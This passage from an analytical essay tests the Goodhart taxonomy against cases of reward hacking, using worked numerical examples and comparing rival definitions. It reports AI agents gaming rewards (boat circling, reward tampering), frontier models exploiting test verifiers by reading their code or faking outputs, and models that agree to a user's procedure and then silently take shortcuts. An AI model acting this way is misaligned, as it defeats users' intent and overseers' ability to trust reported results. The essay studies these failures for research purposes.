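| Ideal to model | The formalism can't fully express the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering with the reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None assigned |

They chose the regressional label because even the best proxy in a limited formalism reaches its maximum at a slightly different point than the goal does. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore also selects for the difference between the two.

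Krakovna and Kumar's example of specification gaming is a boat race. The designers want the agent to follow the track, but it scores more by going in circles and hitting the same reward blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and Kumar describe the intended strategy as a local maximum of the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following the track earns 1,000 points, any small detour earns less, and circling earns 1,500. A designer who tried only small detours would think the reward was sound. They call the switch to circling a change of regime, because the agent is no longer doing the kind of racing the designers wrote the reward for.

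Side effects are extremal for a different reason. If a robot's reward ignores whether it breaks a vase, a careful route and a destructive one can both earn the maximum reward. Because the reward is "flat" with respect to the vase, it has many more best solutions than the goal does, and most of them are bad. Krakovna and Kumar class this as model insufficiency.

For tampering, they use a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds, where the goal is to deliver diamonds. The agent can change the reward function so it also rewards rocks. This raises the reward without delivering more diamonds, so they classify the failure as causal.

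The boat race could also be classified as causal Goodhart, which Krakovna and Kumar define as the agent intervening to raise the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Driving in circles fits that definition. They separate the boat race from tampering because the designers chose a bad reward for the boat, whereas tampering exploits a flaw in the implementation. Someone who asked only how the agent raised its score might classify both as causal.

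They had doubts of their own. A badly chosen formalism can differ from the goal in systematic ways, which would produce extremal effects where their table lists regressional ones. They also couldn't place the adversarial category, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal. They moved mesa-optimization from the third gap to the fourth, but thought it could take any of the four forms when viewed as a problem in its own right.

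Two people worked out the mapping together, so it can't show whether others would have reached it independently. They asked readers to point out correspondences that looked wrong.

### Exploits in Terminal Wrench

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attempt, used recorded behavior. It contains 331 tasks, drawn from popular tests of AI agents, that an agent can complete to the satisfaction of an automatic check, or verifier, without doing the work as intended. It also includes 3,632 runs in which one of three frontier models exploited the verifier, and 2,352 legitimate runs.

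Belenky, Itria and Johns used these runs in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (June 2026). They write that the dataset's 11 types of exploit map onto the four Goodhart categories, but they assign only four of the types. They classify hollow implementations and faked outputs as extremal, and reading the verifier's source code to extract the expected answers as adversarial. They classify constraint loopholes, where the agent satisfies the letter of the task but not its intent, as causal. They assign none to the regressional category.

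These assignments come with at most a phrase of explanation and no procedure that another person could repeat. Each one also covers every run of its type. For future work, Belenky and colleagues propose labeling each run separately, together with the verifier defect that made the exploit possible.

That project would immediately run into a problem, because the models in these runs had instructions to hack the verifier. Belenky and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between the proxy and the true objective, and all 3,632 runs seem to meet that definition. A model that follows those instructions by writing a hollow implementation is exploiting the gap as actively as one that reads the verifier's code.

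Belenky and colleagues first hoped to derive a taxonomy from the data. They trained a small model to group similar runs, asked a language model to name the groups, and fed the names back into training. Three rounds produced four names. The groups were almost unrelated to whether a run was a hack (adjusted mutual information 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match), and the names reflected the wording of the naming prompt. This is weak evidence about the Goodhart categories, because the method couldn't recover even the simpler distinction between hacks and honest runs.

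### Pace's changes of mind

Ben Pace's post *Goodhart Taxonomy: Agreement* applies the categories to agreement, an everyday proxy for good reasoning and communication. Many examples were easy to sort. The person who agrees with you most may simply share your background (regressional) or be a yes-man who wants something from you (adversarial). If you believe agreement produces good reasoning, you may push for agreement directly (causal).

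Power was harder to categorize. People tend to agree with their boss, so gaining power raises agreement without improving anyone's reasoning. In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, Pace reports labeling this case adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and asks whether anyone would argue for extremal, the remaining category.

Pace thought the failure looked adversarial if employees flatter a manager to get ahead. If a well-meaning manager notices that speaking forcefully brings agreement and does it more, Pace thought it felt regressional, because the manager had found a "noise variable". Under the 2018 definitions, this second case looks causal, since the manager is intervening to raise the proxy. The word "power" covers both cases, and part of the reason the example is hard to classify is that it doesn't specify who acts and why. A one-line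 entry in a list of AI failures could easily omit the same facts.

Pace was also unsure about two of the boundaries between categories. Many of the causal examples seemed to Pace as if they could be moved back to regressional. Regressional and extremal also seemed to be the same type of error, "just with a whopping quantitative distinction between them", with regressional covering the normal range of experience. *Embedded Agency* similarly compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation.

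One reader of Pace's post wrote that a regressional proxy fails as soon as you optimize it, while an extremal one works for a while and then fails. The reader's example of a regressional failure was someone who treats an empty inbox as a sign of finished work and sets up a filter to delete all incoming mail. Under the 2018 paper's definitions, however, a regressional proxy keeps working under optimization, and deleting the mail would be metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart.

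Garrabrant's original post classified the way correlated measures diverge at the extremes as regressional, but a reader would have classified it as extremal. Garrabrant kept his label but said that the two categories can't be completely separated, because the regressional effect is always present.

Pace still found the exercise worthwhile. Looking for causal failures produced a long list of examples, which fell into three groups. The categories can therefore help people think of possible failures even when they can't settle on a label.

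### Changing definitions

Some of the disagreement arises because people have changed the definitions when restating them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) uses "regressional Goodharting" for the general tendency of a measure and its target to diverge under optimization. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) define the regressional category as failures where the difference between the proxy and the goal is important. Both descriptions could apply to every failure in the taxonomy.

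*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies AI systems that agree to follow a procedure and then don't. Shin attributes this to training that rewards a model's text without observing its actions, and calls it regressional Goodhart. The table compares this use of the term with four sets of definitions.

| Source | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise | Selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds | An action by the regulator causes the collapse | An agent with different goals causes the collapse |
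| Krakovna and Kumar | Maximizing the proxy also selects for its difference from the goal | The agent leaves the region where proxy and goal are correlated | The agent raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | The agent exploits the proxy to pursue a different goal |
| Gao and colleagues | The reward model depends on noisy features | Outputs fall outside the reward model's training data | A generalization of regressional: a feature correlates with the goal, but selecting on it doesn't help | The trained model manipulates the proxy |
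| Belenky and colleagues | The correlation degrades under optimization pressure | Past a threshold, more optimization makes the goal worse | Proxy and goal share a cause, which optimizing the proxy doesn't move | An optimizer actively exploits the gap |
| Shin | The reward covers text but not behavior | Not used | Not used | Not used |

The definition of the causal category varies the most. For Manheim and Garrabrant, a failure is causal when the regulator (the party relying on the measure) causes it by intervening, and adversarial when another agent causes it. For Krakovna and Kumar, the agent can be the one that intervenes, so tampering counts as causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the regressional category as a special case of the causal one, so two people using its definition could correctly give the same failure different labels.

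Belenky and colleagues' definition of regressional Goodhart is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect in general. Read literally, it would cover almost everything in the other three columns. Yet Belenky and colleagues assign no exploits to the regressional category. Anyone who accepts the objection that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law would drop the regressional column.

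#### One case, two labels

Belenky and colleagues illustrate the regressional category with a user who asks a coding agent to "make it fast". Fast code tends to be good code when the agent makes an ordinary effort, but this correlation no longer holds under heavy optimization, when the agent writes fast code that is impossible to maintain.

In a hypothetical example, quality rises with speed until the program runs three times as fast as before, and any further speed comes from tricks that leave quality unchanged on average. Belenky and colleagues' definition makes this regressional, because the correlation has degraded but extra speed does no harm. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition makes it extremal, because the old relationship stops holding at a threefold speedup and the example involves no noise.

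The labels can also switch in the other direction. The decline that heavy-tailed independent noise produces is regressional under Manheim and Garrabrant's wording and extremal under Belenky and colleagues', so neither pair of definitions is simply a looser version of the other.

Shin's main case also changes label. A user tells an AI system to open each of 50 files individually. The system agrees but then processes them all with a single batched command. Six models did this kind of thing in all 60 sessions where the instructions added no special emphasis. Shin argues on theoretical grounds that if the reward depends only on text, policies that behave differently can earn the same maximum reward, even though some serve the user better than others. Krakovna and Kumar explain the broken vase in almost exactly the same way, and they class it as extremal.

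The label matters because Garrabrant advises choosing the highest proxy value in a regressional case but stopping short of it in an extremal one. Neither label explains the pattern in Shin's results very well. If compliance varied independently of the text, selecting on the text wouldn't change the compliance rate. But that independence wouldn't explain why the models followed instructions to record the reasons for their decisions 97% of the time but never followed the instruction to read files one by one. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not careful procedure. Having a shortcut also mattered, since removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to about 75%.

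### Agreement between raters

There appears to be no published study that measures how often independent raters assign the same failures to the same Goodhart categories. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Several people would label the same cases without consulting each other, and the researchers would compare their agreement with what chance would produce. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

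It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

Researchers have tested whether people agree when they sort AI failures using other classifications. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labeled 536 failures of systems made up of several language models. When each annotator chose one main category per failure, pairs agreed about 90% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62. Those figures imply that chance would have produced about 73% agreement, probably because most of the failures belonged to one category.

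Agreement was lower when annotators could assign several categories to a case. All three annotators chose the same set in 280 of the 536 cases, and kappa for one category was only 0.37. Allowing several categories per case suits the Goodhart categories better than allowing only one, because Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together.

Clear rules seem to help raters agree. For *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of why coding agents fail, a second author labeled 100 failures without seeing the labels that an automatic rule had assigned. The definitions were written as a series of steps ending in exactly one category. With the categories merged into three broad classes, the person and the rule agreed on 90 cases, for a kappa of 0.80. The person chose coherence collapse in all ten disagreements. The Goodhart categories have no comparable series of steps, so raters have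 no rule for choosing between two categories that both fit.

#### Why agreeing on hacks isn't enough

Researchers have studied whether a run is a hack at all much more than which category it belongs to. Bercovich and colleagues had a language model rate how suspicious each run looked. Given a random hack and a random legitimate run, it rated the hack more suspicious 97% of the time, or 92% when the agent's reasoning was missing. The two judges in BaitBench also decided only whether each run was a hack.

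These decisions don't identify a category. A judge can recognize a hack by seeing that the run passed the check without doing the intended work, but choosing a category also requires knowing why the run could pass that way. Suppose two raters recognize all 100 hacks in a sample, 60 of which are hollow implementations. One rater calls those 60 extremal, as Belenky and colleagues do. The other calls them causal, because the agent forced the test result up without improving the program. If the raters agree on the category of the other 40, they agree on 100% of the hacks but only 40% of the categories.

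Raters also need the right records. Shin asked nine people to judge from text alone whether an AI system had followed its instructions. Their kappa was 0.13, and the majority recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied. Scoring based on logs of the system's actions agreed with a human reference at a kappa above 0.80. Logs would help with the Goodhart categories too, since they show whether an agent changed a test or read the verifier's code. But they don't show what range of data the designers used to build the proxy, which a rater would need to know to call a failure extremal, and they often contain little evidence of the agent's goal.

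Other classifications avoid some of these difficulties by using criteria that are easier to observe. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) sorts exploits by which protection in the evaluator failed. In one exploit, AI research agents privately ran the same method many times with different random seeds and reported only the best result. Akhbari attributes this to weak control of variance. Anyone can check this by seeing whether the evaluator accepted a score from a single run. A rater using the Goodhart categories could call the same exploit regressional, because the best of many noisy results overstates the method's quality, or adversarial, because the agents hid the other runs.

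## Which failures fit none of the categories, or several?

Raters may disagree about how to classify a failure because the records leave out facts they need. A fairer test of the categories uses failures whose mechanism researchers already know, either because they built it or because a proof describes it.

### A decline without noise

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small decision problems in which the proxy is fixed and free of random error, and there is no second agent to exploit it. As they optimized the proxy, performance on the goal could still rise and then fall because of limits on what an agent can do.

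In an invented example, a cleaning robot divides a nine-hour shift between sweeping, washing and idling. The proxy M assigns 2 points to each hour of sweeping, 1 to washing and 0 to idling, while the goal G assigns 1, 3 and 0. The robot starts with three hours of each and changes its schedule in whatever direction raises M fastest.

The reward rate for washing is exactly the average of the three rates, so at first the robot keeps its washing hours unchanged and sweeps during hours it used to spend idle. This raises both M and G. Once no idle hours remain, the robot can sweep more only by washing less, which raises M but lowers G.

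| Schedule | Sweeping | Washing | Idling | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h | 9 | 12 |
| No idling left | 6 h | 3 h | 0 h | 15 | 15 |
| Best for M | 9 h | 0 h | 0 h | 18 | 9 |

Each schedule is a point in a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time sweeping, all of it washing, or all of it idling. M and G each rise steadily in one direction across the triangle, and these directions are about 71 degrees apart. Because this angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in M's direction also raises G. But the path soon reaches the edge where idling is zero and has to turn along it. The new direction is about 131 degrees from G's, so G falls.

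Larger problems work the same way in more dimensions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Karwowski and colleagues represent it by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and an optimizer runs into one face after another, turning each time. Each turn may start a decline in G. The risk increases along the path and with the angle between M and G.

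The experiments measured how often this happens in generated grid worlds, tree-shaped problems and random problems. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a second, randomly drawn reward. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In separate runs, larger angles tended to go with larger falls (correlation 0.29), as the geometry implies, and with earlier peaks. The number of states made no clear difference.

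The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the angle between M and G is at most θ, the optimizer should stop as soon as the next step would satisfy

(rise in M) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (rise in M per unit distance if nothing were in the way).

In the example, M rises half as fast after the turn at the edge, so for any θ above 30 degrees the rule stops the robot at the edge, where G peaks along this path.

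In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle could start to fall, even if the true goal would have kept rising. Suppose G instead assigned 3 to sweeping, 0 to washing and 2 to idling. Its angle to M would be the same, so the rule would stop the robot at the same schedule, with G at 18, although sweeping for the whole shift would have given 27.

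The robot's failure is regressional under Krakovna and Kumar's broader definition, because sweeping is the only job that M scores above its real worth. It isn't regressional in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because selecting on independent noise can't lower the goal below its starting average, and here G falls from 12 to 9. It isn't adversarial, because there is no second agent. It also isn't causal by the test of comparing found and forced cases, because nine hours of sweeping are worth the same however the robot came to do them.

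Extremal Goodhart is the closest of the four categories. M and G rise together and then separate under further optimization. Garrabrant gave a similar example in 2017, with two correlated variables confined to a circle. But neither of the mathematical models in the 2018 paper describes the robot. The regime doesn't change, because an hour of each job is worth the same in every schedule. The failure also doesn't depend on the robot leaving the range of earlier data, because a designer who observed every possible schedule equally often would still find a positive correlation of 0.33 between M and G.

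### A proxy that leaves things out

The robot's proxy covered every job but gave them the wrong weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider proxies that omit some things altogether. In their model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a resource constraint limits them jointly. A machine then maximizes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. If the process settles in one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it further to raise one that the proxy counts.

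Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each (these values are invented), that none can fall below zero, and that the system shifts resources evenly.

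| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point through each attribute's sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. In this example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, a unit of resources therefore does seven times as much good in revenue as in well-being. When all the attributes are at 5, the sensitivities are equal, and any further transfer costs more than it gains. They also prove that, when returns diminish enough, optimization eventually drives utility below any level one cares to name, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

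The label "extremal" fits this curve and implies stopping before the extreme, which is good advice here. The sensitivities also show when to stop, and other remedies follow from the model. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe, but in the example it would allow no improvement, because the starting state already uses all the resources. Another is to keep changing the proxy so that it covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, while holding the rest constant. That process ends at the best state, with all four attributes at 5.

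The right label also depends on why the designers trusted the proxy, which is not part of the model. Suppose they had compared many platforms, each dividing its resources evenly among the four attributes. Platforms with more resources do better on every attribute, so the proxy predicts utility well, and a platform with a proxy score of 14.1 has a utility of 28.3. Forcing the original platform's score up to 14.1 gives a utility of only 14.1. By the found-and-forced test, this failure is causal, with resources as the shared cause. If the designers had instead watched one platform make small shifts from its starting point, the same failure would look extremal, even though the equations for the optimized platform are identical.

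### Legal answers that run out of room

Something similar seems to have happened to the legal model in *Better Call Reward*. It answered yes-or-no questions, and its training proxy counted citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the response contained a verdict or whether that verdict was right. The model was instructed to put its verdict at the end of the response, which could not exceed 256 tokens.

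The researchers also tracked a "true reward" of 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. During training the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero even though the model mostly stopped giving verdicts. Before training, 50% of responses were right, 40% were wrong and 10% gave no verdict, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right, 4% were wrong and 89% gave no verdict, for an average of about 0.03. The true reward barely moved because giving no verdict scores about the same on average as guessing.

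The responses had grown from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half. The proxy score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which don't fit within the 256-token limit, so a verdict placed last could be cut off. The model may also have learned not to give one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but running the trained model with a higher limit would.

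If the limit was responsible, this is an unusually good example of extremal Goodhart, because the boundary between regimes was known before training began and anyone could have compared 308 words with 256 tokens. If the model had instead learned to avoid verdicts, raising the limit would not bring them back, and the boundary would explain little.

It could also be called causal. Good legal writing tends to contain citations and legal terms, and training added them without any clear improvement in the reasoning. In one set of 84 responses, the trained model named *Boxx v. Long* five times, which looks more like a memorized pattern than research. But causal Goodhart requires the proxy and the goal to be correlated at the outset. In the model's answers before training, a score that mostly measured length was slightly lower for correct answers, so the positive correlation would have to come from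 lawyers' writing instead.

The regressional category fits less well. If the proxy were only noise, selecting on it should have left accuracy near 50%. Of the roughly 35 responses from the trained model that contained a verdict, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training, so the model may have reasoned as well as before. That is too few responses to be sure, and it would not explain why the other responses lacked a verdict.

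Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had a goal beyond its reward, although the paper's subtitle calls the behavior "strategic abstention", which sounds adversarial. The paper's proof shows only that, among responses of the same length and style, never giving a verdict scores at least as well as giving one. A long response with a verdict can score just as well unless the verdict takes up space where other text would earn more reward.

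Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes the case better than any of the four labels. The 256 tokens are the limited resource, and the verdict is the omitted attribute, which optimization deprived of tokens. The model leads directly to the two easiest remedies in *Better Call Reward*, which are to ask for the verdict first and to stop rewarding length before the limit.

### Errors from noise and errors from the model

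*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* contains cases where regressional and extremal errors are hard to separate, even though they are supposed to have different sources.

In its noiseless example, a misfitted model leads to the choice of a worthless treatment. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 10 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The best-fitting straight line through the origin has a typical error of only 0.6, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 9.95 at a dose of 1, where the real benefit is 0. Averaged over all doses, the line slightly underestimates the benefit. The overestimate appears only because the decision-maker picks the dose with the highest prediction, as in an ordinary winner's curse, except that the error comes from misfit rather than noise.

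A second example shows that even a model of the right form can fail. Suppose refugees can go to city A or city B, but nearly everyone in the data went to B. Education improves employment by b per unit in both cities. With so little data from A, the analyst can barely tell whether education helps everywhere or only in B. The analyst therefore regularizes the model, which means penalizing large coefficients so that the model doesn't fit noise. The penalty splits the effect evenly, attributing b/2 to education in general and b/2 to education in B. The model then predicts that less educated people will do better in A, and that sending them there will raise the average outcome by

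b / (2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b.

The real gain is zero. Checking the plan with a second model trained on fresh data doesn't help, because regularization splits the effect the same way.

Without regularization, the estimates would be unbiased but very noisy, and choosing the best-looking plan would produce regressional error. Regularization reduces the noise but adds a systematic error where data are scarce, and the selection then favors plans that this error makes look better. Regularization therefore replaces some regressional error with extremal error, and the strength of the penalty determines how much of each remains.

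The researchers found large false gains in a more realistic simulation too. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees in 43 locations and used them to assign another 1,000. By design, no assignment could raise expected employment, but the standard evaluation method produced estimated gains of around 60%. When the researchers evaluated the assignments using models trained on resampled data, the false gain mostly disappeared for one type of model, shrank for another and persisted for a third. Any part of the gain that entirely new data would remove is regressional, and the rest is extremal. Because the resampled data overlapped with the original, these results don't show how large each part was.

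### Rival schemes

Other classifications handle some of these cases better. Mateusz's post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research organization Convergence Analysis, sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong about cause and effect. The optimizer can be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), the form of those effects (function), or the distribution of chance factors (randomness). The post also distinguishes mistakes by when they arose. The optimizer may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed, or the optimizer's own action may have had effects that its causal diagram left out.

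That last possibility fits the legal model well, because adding words affected the verdict through the token limit, and the reward omitted that link. The misfitted dose curve is a functional error. The scheme is less informative about the robot, because everyone may understand correctly what each hour of work does. The proxy's weights are wrong, which could be called a functional error, but the same could be said of any bad proxy.

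Pure selection also fits this scheme poorly. Mateusz explains regressional Goodhart as an intervention that affects the measure both directly and through the target, because the chance factors in these diagrams don't respond to interventions. But a coach who picks the tallest of 100 players hasn't intervened on anyone's height.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, don't sort failures by cause at all. They call a proxy M and a goal G hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

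M(π) < M(π′) and G(π) > G(π′).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical but particularly strict. The robot example shows how strict it is. Suppose M now gives 1 point for an hour of either sweeping or washing, and G is as before. M and G never rank two policies in opposite orders if the robot must spend the whole shift on one activity, but they do if it can divide its time. For example, nine hours of sweeping score 9 on both M and G, while eight hours of washing and one of idling score 8 on M and 24 on G.

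Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

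Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. With the revised M, the robot would replace its idle hours with equal amounts of sweeping and washing, and G would rise from 12 to 18 without ever falling. The definition of hackability also covers nearly every proxy that Karwowski and colleagues tested, although only about a fifth of them produced a decline. But it misses the failure in the refugee simulation. Every assignment there has the same expected employment, so the goal is constant and the proxy and goal count as unhackable, even though the predicted gain of 60% is false.

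*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the ordinary behavior the designer had in mind. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under that policy, and optimizing the proxy must give a lower true reward than the base policy does. The original robot meets both conditions. At the start, the correlation between M and G across the hours of its shift is 0.33, and G ends at 9, below its initial 12.

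This definition leads to a numerical guarantee. If r is the initial correlation, ΔM and ΔG are the changes from the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, then

ΔG/σ_G ≥ (1/r) · (ΔM/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the new behavior departs from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the agent does something much more often than before. For six hours of sweeping and three of washing, the formula guarantees that G rises by at least 1.5 over the shift, and the actual rise is 3. For nine hours of sweeping, the formula allows G to fall by up to 3.8, and the actual fall is 3. The designer could calculate these limits before optimizing, from only the initial correlation, the two spreads and the planned schedule.

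Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, including a traffic simulator, an insulin controller and a language model. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward at first, but optimizing it without a penalty lowered the true reward below the base policy's. Adding a penalty based on χ² could raise the true reward above the base policy's. Most of these settings were already established examples of reward hacking, so the results mainly show that the definition agrees with common usage.

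The definition misses declines that stop at the starting level. If washing were worth 2 in G instead of 3, G would rise from 9 to 12 and fall back to 9, which doesn't count as hacking. The legal model's failure might not count either, because its proxy may not have been positively correlated with correctness to begin with.

| Case | Closest of the four categories | Mateusz | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
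|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Extremal, though the usual mechanism is absent | Functional, at a stretch | Hackable | Hacking |
| Content recommendation | Extremal or causal, depending on why designers trusted the proxy | Structural | Hackable | Hacking, if the proxy was correlated at first |
| Legal model | Extremal, if the token limit was responsible | Structural, through the optimizer's own action | Hackable | Unclear |
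| Misfitted dose curve | Extremal | Functional | Hackable | Hacking |
| Simulated refugees | Regressional and extremal | Functional, with some randomness | Unhackable | Not hacking |

The two formal definitions give clearer results than the four categories, but they determine only whether optimization can or did make things worse, not why. For the recommender and the legal model, where the cause affects the choice of remedy, the structural scheme is more useful than either.

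### Were there only ever meant to be four?

Garrabrant proposed "at least" four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant expected several of them to operate together. A failure that fits none of the categories, or more than one, therefore doesn't contradict their account.

It also leaves room for a fifth mechanism, which the robot, the recommender and probably the legal model share. In each, the proxy undervalues or omits something that competes for a limited resource (time, attention or tokens). Optimization can help while some of the resource is unused or the trade is still worthwhile, but eventually it takes too much from whatever the proxy neglects. Calling these cases extremal hides this shared mechanism and makes the remedy, rewarding what the proxy neglects, less obvious.

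But if any misfit can become a new category and any failure that fits several categories counts as expected overlap, no failure can be evidence against the taxonomy as a whole. Only claims about the individual categories remain testable. Overlap can also leave people without usable advice. In the refugee example, an analyst who knows only that both categories apply still doesn't know whether to regularize more or less.
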